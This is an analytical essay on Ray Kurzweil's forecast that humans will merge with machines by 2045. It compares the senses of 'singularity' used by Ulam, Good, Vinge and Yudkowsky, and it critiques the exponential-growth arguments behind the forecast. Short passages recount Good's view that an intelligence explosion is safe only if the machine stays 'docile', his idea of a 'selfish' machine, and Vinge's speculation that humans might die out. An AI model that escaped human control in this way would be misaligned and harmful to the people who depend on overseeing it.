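# The singularity thesis: multiplying human intelligence by merging with machines

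## The thesis and the ideas it rests on

The singularity thesis is the forecast that around 2045 humans will multiply their intelligence, perhaps a billionfold, by merging their minds with machine intelligence. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made it famous and has restated it in books and interviews for more than twenty years. Other writers use the word "singularity" for different forecasts, in many of which machines advance rapidly while humans stay as they are. For example, Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders think the singularity has begun, but he meant a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up with, which doesn't require humans to merge with machines. Kurzweil's forecast should therefore have its own name, and "the merger thesis" is the natural one.

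Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. At twelve he was building computing devices from surplus parts, and in 1965 he enrolled at MIT, where he studied with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. According to the biographical note in Kurzweil's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his inventions include a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and a synthesizer that can imitate a grand piano. He has also received the US National Medal of Technology and holds a research post at Google. Kurzweil recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that in the 1970s he came to think most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design for the parts that would exist when he finished, and his forecasts grew out of those models.

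He now also has a professional interest in one of the technologies the thesis depends on. In September 2026 he became an advisor to Subsense, whose system for connecting brains to computers involves snorting nanoparticles (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company describes its devices as non-surgical (Subsense, 2026).

### How the wording changed

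*Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) reports the interview that produced the best-known version of the thesis. Kurzweil said he had set 2045 as the date when humans "will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" "by merging with the ...". His statement makes four claims: when this will happen, how much intelligence will grow, how it will grow (by merging), and whose intelligence will grow (ours). Only the date has stayed the same since 2005.

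In 2005, Kurzweil's claim was about total intelligence. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the nonbiological intelligence (his term for machine intelligence) created in the year 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". This compares everything that a civilisation's machines add in a single year with the combined intelligence of everyone alive in 2005. The claim could come true without any individual becoming cleverer, because all of the added intelligence could be in data centres.

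By 2011 people and machines were being counted together rather than compared with each other. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), a notice from a technology-ethics institute, reports that Kurzweil forecast a billionfold expansion in the intelligence of "our human machine civilization". The 2017 sentence refers to humans instead of a civilisation. It also adds the word "effective", which suggests a measure of what people can accomplish with all available aids, not with the brain alone.

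Kurzweil later gave lower numbers. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he expected us to multiply our intelligence "many millions fold". In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to his 2005 book, he writes that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". Here he compares each person's extended mind with that person's biological mind.

The first version compares civilisations and the last compares individuals. The two ratios would agree if everybody received an equal share of the machine intelligence, but the 2005 statement includes no promise about shares. The change from civilisations to individuals cannot by itself explain the drop from a billion to some millions, because equal shares would leave the ratio unchanged. I would not rely heavily on any of the figures.

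In the same 2005 text Kurzweil also imagined a civilisation "with its intelligence multiplied trillions-fold", and in that year's book he gave "trillions of trillions" for the end of the century. Both figures make more sense as expressions of an increase too large to picture than as measurements.

Kurzweil also changed how he related merging to the Singularity. In the 2005 questions and answers, he called the intimate merger of humans with their technology "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves so fast that unenhanced people could no longer follow. The 2005 book already ties the two more closely, and by 2024 merging had become the Singularity itself. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, quotes Kurzweil's statement in the later book that the millions-fold expansion of intelligence is "the core of my definition of the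 Singularity".

### How the merger is supposed to come about

Kurzweil's argument begins with exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each time. His 2005 book illustrates this with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. For months the owner sees only tiny patches. He goes on holiday when less than 1 percent of the water is covered, and a few weeks later the pads have covered the lake and killed his fish. Seven doublings are enough to do this, because they multiply the area by 128. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil often points out that he has lived through a billionfold increase in computing power per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview*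 (2009), he compared the computer he shared with fellow students at MIT with the one in a mobile phone, which was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful.

He compares computers with brains in calculations per second (cps), a measure on which machines keep improving while brains stay the same. He estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> cps, or ten quadrillion, would do the work of all the regions of one human brain, and he notes that some estimates are a hundred times lower. *Reinventing humanity* (2006), his article in The Futurist, gives about 10<sup>26</sup> cps for all human brains together.

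The next stage is human-level AI, which Kurzweil has expected by 2029 since his 1999 book. On the radio programme Science Friday, he described it as a computer that can do anything a human can do. His test for it is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide much of its ability, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. Human-level AI in his sense would therefore exceed the best humans in most fields. It is close to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, which he expects in the 2030s.

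Kurzweil expects people to connect themselves to it in that same decade, through the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which does most of our higher thinking. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and he wants one that can link the neocortex to "virtual neurons" running on remote computers. His proposal has long relied on nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and pass signals between neurons and machines.

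He writes in the 2024 book that the nonbiological part of a mind will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. After that, only the nonbiological part will grow, almost all of it outside the skull. Neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, and the circuits keep improving. Once the ratio reaches a million, the brain a person was born with will supply about one millionth of that person's total capacity.

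### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the merger within a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs by how information is stored and processed. In the first, atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. In the second, life records it in DNA, and in the third, animals process it in brains. The fourth begins when humans make technology that stores and manipulates information outside the body. The fifth is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads outward from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computing material. The methods developed in each epoch are used to build the next, and the pace increases. Evolution added roughly a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, whereas engineers double the computing power a dollar buys about every sixteen months. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that humanity was still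 in the fourth epoch, and he expected a machine that passed the Turing test to bring on the fifth.

The scheme explains why Kurzweil regards the merger as the next step in a very old process, but it is weak evidence for the merger. He chose the stages himself, and four past stages would not show that a fifth must follow, let alone that it must consist of people connecting themselves to computers by 2045.

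### Five premises

The argument has to come from elsewhere, and it takes five premises to reach the conclusion that each person's intelligence will multiply.

1. **Computing keeps improving exponentially.** Kurzweil calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns: each advance in an information technology helps to produce the next. His main measure is price-performance, the computing capacity that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. By his 2024 count it had risen about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book appeared.
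2. **More computation yields more intelligence.** In the 2024 book he moves from "millions of times the computational power" to a profound expansion of intelligence within two sentences. He knows that there is a gap to cross. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an earlier statement of his views, he concedes that hardware without the right software is "just an extremely fast calculator", and he relies on brain research to help supply the software.
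3. **Brains can be joined closely to machines.** The link has to carry enough, in both directions, for the machine to take part in thinking. A faster way of typing a question would not do.
4. **The person survives the joining.** Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist". The particles in his brain and body change within weeks, he argues, and what continues is the pattern they make, so a person can outlast a change of material.
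5. **The added intelligence counts as that person's own.** Otherwise the person has acquired a brilliant adviser and is no more intelligent than before.

People accept some of these premises and reject others. The statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, foresaw machines designing ever better machines and concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind". His argument uses something like the first two premises and none of the rest. The philosopher Susan Schneider attacks the fourth. In a passage that appears in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she supposes for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and leave consciousness intact, but argues that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". A third reader might grant survival but doubt the fifth premise. A patient who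 can silently consult a language model through an implant is still the same patient, but it is far from clear that the model's knowledge of chemistry is now hers.

The two claims also require different premises. The 2005 claim about totals requires only the first two. To justify calling that total "ours", Kurzweil adds an argument about its origin. He wrote in The Futurist that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives wholly from a civilisation of humans and machines. He repeated the point to Fortune in November 2026, saying of machine intelligence, "It did not come from Mars. We created that." But something we made is not necessarily ours in the way that a memory or a skill is. The 2024 claim that we will extend our own minds requires machine intelligence to be ours in that way, so it depends on all five premises.

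The later version is therefore more demanding, although its number is smaller. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to give the whole thesis about a 33% chance, before considering whether it could all happen by 2045.

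## What "singularity" means

Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from earlier writers, none of whom used it to mean that people must merge with machines. The word has four main uses, and their proponents disagree about what causes a singularity, what happens to humans afterwards and how anyone could tell it had happened.

### Von Neumann's remark

The oldest of the four comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it made in human life. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not continue.

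That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam puts the sentence before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one, so the phrase may be Ulam's. The quoted sentence concerns a worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and turn to "entirely different things", so the conversation may have been about culture as much as about machines.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. In complex analysis it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible number, so that no value chosen for the point itself would make the function well behaved. Both men knew this. On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "inducing a sort of analytic continuation", which is the mathematician's way of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. A singularity is where that method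 breaks down. If Ulam had the technical meaning in mind, the remark was about the limits of extrapolation: the past is a guide up to a certain point and no further. (By Ulam's account von Neumann forecast the Second World War very well, and then wrongly expected another calamity almost as soon as it ended.)

Ulam attributes the singularity to technological progress in general. He mentions neither superhuman intelligence nor a date, and the only sign that the singularity had occurred would be that life no longer resembled life in the 1950s.

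### Good's explosion

The statistician I. J. Good called runaway machine design an "explosion", and later writers called it a singularity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. People would then hand all scientific and technical problems over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so he wanted people to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under the control of the United Nations.

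The best-known version opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
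4. Those machines could do the same, which sets off an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil's 2005 book quotes this passage at the start of a section but omits the condition.

The third step is sounder than it looks, because a machine that designs better than any person should be able to improve on a machine that people designed. The fourth step also assumes that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, a condition the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later stated. If every ten improvements lead to nine more, a single improvement produces ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If every ten lead to eleven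 more, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but the four steps don't establish that the average is above one.

The figure may also differ between kinds of improvement. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later treatment of Good's idea, separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. An explosion could run on software alone, or it could also need better chips or more factories to make them.

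For Good, the trigger is a machine, and its arrival would be a definite event. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In his account, humans survive as long as the machine is docile.

### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea the next year in the magazine Omni, in a passage that SF Dictionary's *Singularity* reproduces. Once we create intelligences greater than our own, he wrote, history will reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. This concerned him partly as a novelist, because he believed that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war had slowed progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

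Ten years later he worked the idea out for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names the cause as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and lists four ways it might come about:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity
- interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent
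- biologists might improve the human brain

The route through interfaces outlined the merger thesis twelve years before Kurzweil's book, and Vinge thought it might well be easier than building an AI from nothing. Whichever route came first, he argued, progress would be so fast that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". According to a record kept by Elon University, he told Wired in 1995 that he had chosen the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

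Vinge knew of Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress that had become very advanced. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential, because without them there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He wrote that his forecast could fail if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Performance curves would then level off, leaving some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

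He thought humans might die out, or something like them might survive as components of larger minds. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors, but even that troubled him, because a mind that had grown enough might feel little kinship with the person it began as.

Vinge's argument supports only the claim that detailed forecasts fail once something smarter than the forecaster is making the decisions. Some predictions about a superior intellect are still easy. A weak chess player can't guess a strong program's next move but can confidently predict that the program will win. "Completely unknowable" also overstates Vinge's position, since his 1993 paper describes life after the singularity, with minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and that copy and merge pieces of themselves.

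### Kurzweil's metaphor

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a period, whereas Vinge had described it as a point. Kurzweil predicts that technological change during this period will be so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects the exponential growth of technology to lead humans to merge with machines, creating a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots".

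Vinge chose the name "singularity" because he expected human understanding to fail at that point. Kurzweil expects it to fail only for people who don't merge with machines. In 2005 he wrote that the changes would appear to tear the fabric of history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". In his 2024 book he writes that as the transition happens "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". On this view, people who merge with machines would always be able to follow the changes, because their ability to understand would grow along with what they had to understand.

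The later book's definition is also easier to check. It identifies the Singularity with the merger itself, and observers could determine whether anyone had merged with a machine in Kurzweil's sense. Under the earlier definition, they could argue forever about whether human life had been "irreversibly transformed", and some would say that the printing press had already done it.

Kurzweil wrote of the word "singularity" in 2024, "I use the term as a metaphor". He doesn't expect rates of change to become infinite, because exponential growth does not imply infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but it also shows a difficulty with his date for the singularity.

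### Two kinds of growth

In exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil relies on, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>kt</sup>

Here x<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and k is a constant. The value of x is finite at every date. This is also true of what Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself rises exponentially.

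Hyperbolic growth is different. The rate is proportional to the square of the size:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kx<sub>0</sub>t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kx<sub>0</sub>). As that date approaches, x grows without limit, and at that date the equation gives no value. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1, with k = 0.1 per year, so both initially grow at 10 percent a year.

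| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

The exponential quantity doubles about every seven years forever. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Good's explosion would follow this pattern if every generation of machines were twice as capable as the last and took half as long to design its successor. Vinge described something similar when he wrote of ever more intelligent entities appearing "on a still-shorter time scale".

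An exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that humanity was reaching the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the place where an exponential seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Plotting the same curve over a longer period moves the bend to the right. To arrive at 2045, Kurzweil therefore has to decide how much computing power would amount to a transformation and then find the year in which the curve reaches that level. He explains the word "singularity" with the curve y = 1/x, which is a hyperbola rather than the exponential growth he forecasts.

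### The singularity of 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to data on the human population. In a November 1960 article in Science, they forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate. They can form a coalition against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one. So the three let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people:

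dN/dt = aN<sup>1 + 1/k</sup>

N is the population, and a and k are constants fitted to the data. If k is 1, the right-hand side is aN² and the growth is hyperbolic. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best fit had k = 0.99. It gave the population as about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday (strictly, by that number to the power 0.99), with a typical error of about 7 percent. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

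A lecture at RPI, an American university, sets the equation beside the ordinary exponential one. The lecturer comments that growth rates do not generally rise with population in living organisms, "But it fits the data." It went on fitting for decades. Stuart Umpleby, whose website lists the replies to the article, wrote one himself in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

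After that, the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On the day itself, the population was a little over 8 billion.

Population growth fell behind the fitted curve long before the total did. On the curve, the yearly growth rate is 99 percent divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, which makes about 1.5 percent in 1960, 3 percent in 1994 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at around 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. By 1994 it was about half of what the formula required, but fast growth since 1960 had kept the total on schedule. No human population could have followed the curve to the end, since births can't add 14 percent a year, let alone an infinite percentage.

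Population growth slowed because couples in most of the world chose to have fewer children, even as food became more plentiful. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the model's failure to ignoring finite resources, which would have stopped the growth eventually but do not explain the slowdown well. The model's assumption about coalitions failed, because larger and better connected societies turned out to have smaller families. According to the same page, a curve with doomsday in 2100 and k = 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. This is the more damaging criticism, because it means the date's margin of five and a half years was far too narrow.

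"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" was not entirely serious. It predicted that its readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Its practical proposal was to limit the average family to "just a little above two children", which is close to the world average today.

When a fitted equation goes to infinity at a finite date, it is safe to conclude that it will stop applying before then, but this may happen after an enormous change or after hardly any. To tell which, one has to understand what makes the growth rate rise and what could interrupt it. A good fit to two thousand years of data did not provide that understanding in 1960, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion needs it too.

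### Three schools

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted uses of the word "singularity" into three schools of thought. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than intuition suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
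| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds that surpass ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about what follows such minds |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Cleverer minds can make themselves cleverer still | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

The core claims support one another. Technology that accelerates its own progress might well produce minds that surpass ours, such minds could improve themselves, and the result would be strange. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that the future after that point is unpredictable. Such a forecast also assumes a steady pace, which contradicts the strong explosion claim that the pace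 would jump as soon as minds running on transistors took over the research.

Kurzweil does this in his 2005 chapter, which gives a figure for the power of nonbiological intelligence at the end of the century. The conflict also affects his nearer dates. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045, so for sixteen years machines at least as clever as people would be working on better machines while progress followed the same curve as before. If the strong explosion claim is right, that period would be much shorter. The merger thesis depends on those years because surgeons, regulators and brains all need time. If a runaway in machine intelligence finished in 2031, most people would not have had the chance to join it.

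Kurzweil could reply that factories and experiments also take time, and that better thinking alone doesn't speed them up much. This is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with another passage in the same chapter, where he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who make a century of progress in an hour and redesign their own minds to go faster still. That is Good's argument with enhanced humans in place of machines. Yudkowsky complains about writers who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste", and Kurzweil's chapter does a fair amount of this mixing.

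Yudkowsky's classification is slightly too simple. He places Vinge only in the event-horizon school, but Vinge's 1993 paper also describes Good's idea of an "intellectual runaway" as the essence of the Singularity. The classification also doesn't treat merging with machines as a separate idea. It includes brain-computer interfaces only as one way to produce smarter minds, and a reader could accept all three core claims while believing that all of those minds will be machines.

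### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several prominent people in the technology industry announced that the singularity had begun. The fullest statement came from Stripe (2026), the payments company founded by Patrick and John Collison, which told its investors in August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Patrick Collison had already been counting the days, and in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* he called the day of the event "day 120".

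Fortune quoted the letter as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which is a larger claim than the letter makes. The letter describes a decision about how to run a company. Its signatories call the term "fuzzy", distance themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and say they saw "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start firms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company now uses the decision to argue that being privately held suits so consequential a moment, which makes a stock market listing look unlikely.

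This is the accelerating-change sense, in a mild form. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to the company's services rose 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump it had seen, and that incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled. But we can't tell from a single year's jump whether growth is hyperbolic, exponential at a faster rate, or returning to its old rate after a one-time rise. Some of the rise also reflects a change in how people work. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data in which one-person firms had increased by 20 percent since 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. Vinge would probably have classed all this as technical riches. ftav criticized the letter more harshly in *the silicon god delusion*, complaining of "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty".

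Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". It is unclear from that sentence alone which sense he meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July and called it "hugely positive". He also described the transition as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. That puts him in the accelerating-change school, but it leaves unclear why the singularity would have begun in 2026. In 2025 he had written that AI was past the "event horizon".

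Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to using a definition. He told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun this year, citing Vinge for the idea that it is the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to match. In his newsletter, Clark writes of getting "deeper into the singularity" and expects strange economic effects, such as soaring prices for ordinary computers. Mathematics provides good evidence for his version. In October, as Kahn reports, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expect to spend months or even years working through the proofs.

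Vinge meant more than this by "singularity." He expected models of the future to become useless, but Clark still has economic expectations, and the Collisons still have a growth plan and a view about which of their products will sell. The cause Vinge named, "greater than human intelligence," may be closer than that effect. Machines now outdo people at proving theorems, but whether that is enough depends on how many other abilities one thinks the phrase should cover.

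Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", suggesting that most of the change is still ahead. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", so on a loose enough reading this early period has lasted more than twenty years.

Nobody claims in any of the five statements that a person has merged with a machine. Musk and Altman have both described merging as something people will eventually have to do to keep control of superintelligent machines. If the singularity has already begun and merging is still to come, then merging isn't part of what they mean by "singularity". In Kurzweil's 2024 sense, the Singularity has not started, because nobody's neocortex is connected to virtual neurons in the cloud.

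## Accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates depend on the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance helps to produce the next. He applies it both to the price of computing, which engineers have tracked for decades, and to the overall pace of technological change, which has no agreed unit. The evidence that the law holds for computing prices is good, and readers can easily take it as evidence that the law holds for technology as a whole.

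### From feedback to a curve

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) contains a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are constants. He makes two assumptions:

V = C<sub>1</sub>W

dW/dt = C<sub>2</sub>V

The first means that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers. The second means that better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster, because engineers use them to design the next generation more cheaply and quickly. Putting the first into the second gives

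dW/dt = C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>2</sub>W, so W = W<sub>0</sub>e<sup>C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>2</sub>t</sup>

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. Suppose engineers know enough to raise computing power by half in a year. If their tools never improved, they would add the same amount every year and have six times the original power after ten years. If the tools improve along with the computers, power grows by half every year and reaches about 58 times the original in the same period.

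Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. The second is much less safe, and he gives no argument for it. It holds only if doubling the computing power doubles the amount of new knowledge produced, however much people already know. If people make the easy discoveries first, the same computing power will produce less new knowledge over time, and growth will be slower than exponential.

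He then adds money. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, so he lets spending N grow exponentially too, at a rate g. New knowledge now depends on N times V, and the solution is

W = W<sub>0</sub>e<sup>(k/g)(e<sup>gt</sup> − 1)</sup>

where k is the growth rate at the start. This is Kurzweil's "double exponential". (The formula he printed is different. It simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. The slip does little harm, because his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

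### The price of computing

Kurzweil proposed the second exponential because of his data. He had plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards.

A newer graph in the 2024 book covers 1939 to 2023 on a scale of seventeen powers of ten. Kurzweil now describes the trend as "a roughly straight line". The 11,200-fold gain since 2005 is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months.

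| Period | Time for price-performance to double |
|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Around 2000 | 1 year |
| 2005–2023 | 16 months |

The first three rows are from the 2001 essay, which also gives a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines. Extended to 2005 through 2023, the formula predicts a gain of about 220,000-fold, roughly twenty times the gain Kurzweil later counted. The growth rate has therefore stopped rising, and the double exponential no longer fits. The plain exponential has held for more than eighty years, through several changes of technology.

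How fast the price of computing falls depends on what counts as a calculation. Hobbhahn, Heumos and Besiroglu (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, compared graphics chips on the same 32-bit arithmetic. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. Over eighteen years, those rates give a 150-fold to 400-fold gain. Switching to dedicated circuits for 16-bit numbers gave about another factor of ten. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision, so it is fair to count this gain if the purpose is AI. But chips already work with 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers, so precision can't be reduced much further.

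The law's accuracy also depends on the measure chosen. The 2005 book also charted the clock speed of processors, which stopped rising at a few gigahertz at about the time the book came out, because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and price-performance kept improving. Kurzweil can fairly say that price-performance was the measure that mattered. But someone who had applied the law to clock speed in 2000 would have been badly wrong, with no way to tell from the law that clock speed would stall.

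### S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. What looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling M:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

A quantity on a logistic S-curve grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate when it is at 1 percent of its ceiling, and at 90 percent of that rate when it is at 10 percent. Someone with data from only this early stretch can't tell the S-curve from an exponential or say where the ceiling is.

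Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology eventually levels off. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was an S-curve and would end by 2019. He argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one approaches its limit, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. He counted five computing technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

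No sixth technology has replaced the silicon chip. Instead, manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, though more slowly, began stacking memory in layers, and designed chips for neural networks. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, but mostly wrong about how. His reply explains why earlier limits didn't stop the trend, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will arrive in time or be worth paying for. For example, jet engines replaced propellers when propellers reached their limit, but airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s.

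### The pace of everything else

Kurzweil also claims, more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. In 2001 he concluded from this that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The arithmetic is somewhat generous. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, a century contains about 14,800 years of progress. Getting 20,000 requires crediting every decade with the rate it reaches only at its end. The same shortcut explains his statement that a century of progress would take 25 years, when smooth doubling gives 30. The lack of a unit is a bigger problem than these errors. One can look up a year of progress in computing price-performance, but nobody can say how many years of progress the smartphone was worth, or whether antibiotics were worth more.

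Kurzweil measures progress with a list of milestones rather than a unit. The milestones include the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. But a list can show this pattern even if nothing has accelerated. If someone picks one important event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap will be a tenth of the one before because the list includes more events per year from recent times. A scholar in 1500 could have made a similar list in which history seemed to speed up towards 1500.

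In his 2005 book, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources to try to answer the charge that he had picked events to suit himself. The lists all showed much the same trend, which makes the charge unlikely to be true. They don't remove the bias toward recent events, because the compilers were all looking back from about the same date.

Modis had collected lists of this kind himself. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve. It implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. It also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, which is a strong conclusion to draw from lists of memorable events. If the same milestones can support both an approaching singularity and a coming slowdown, they are poor evidence for either.

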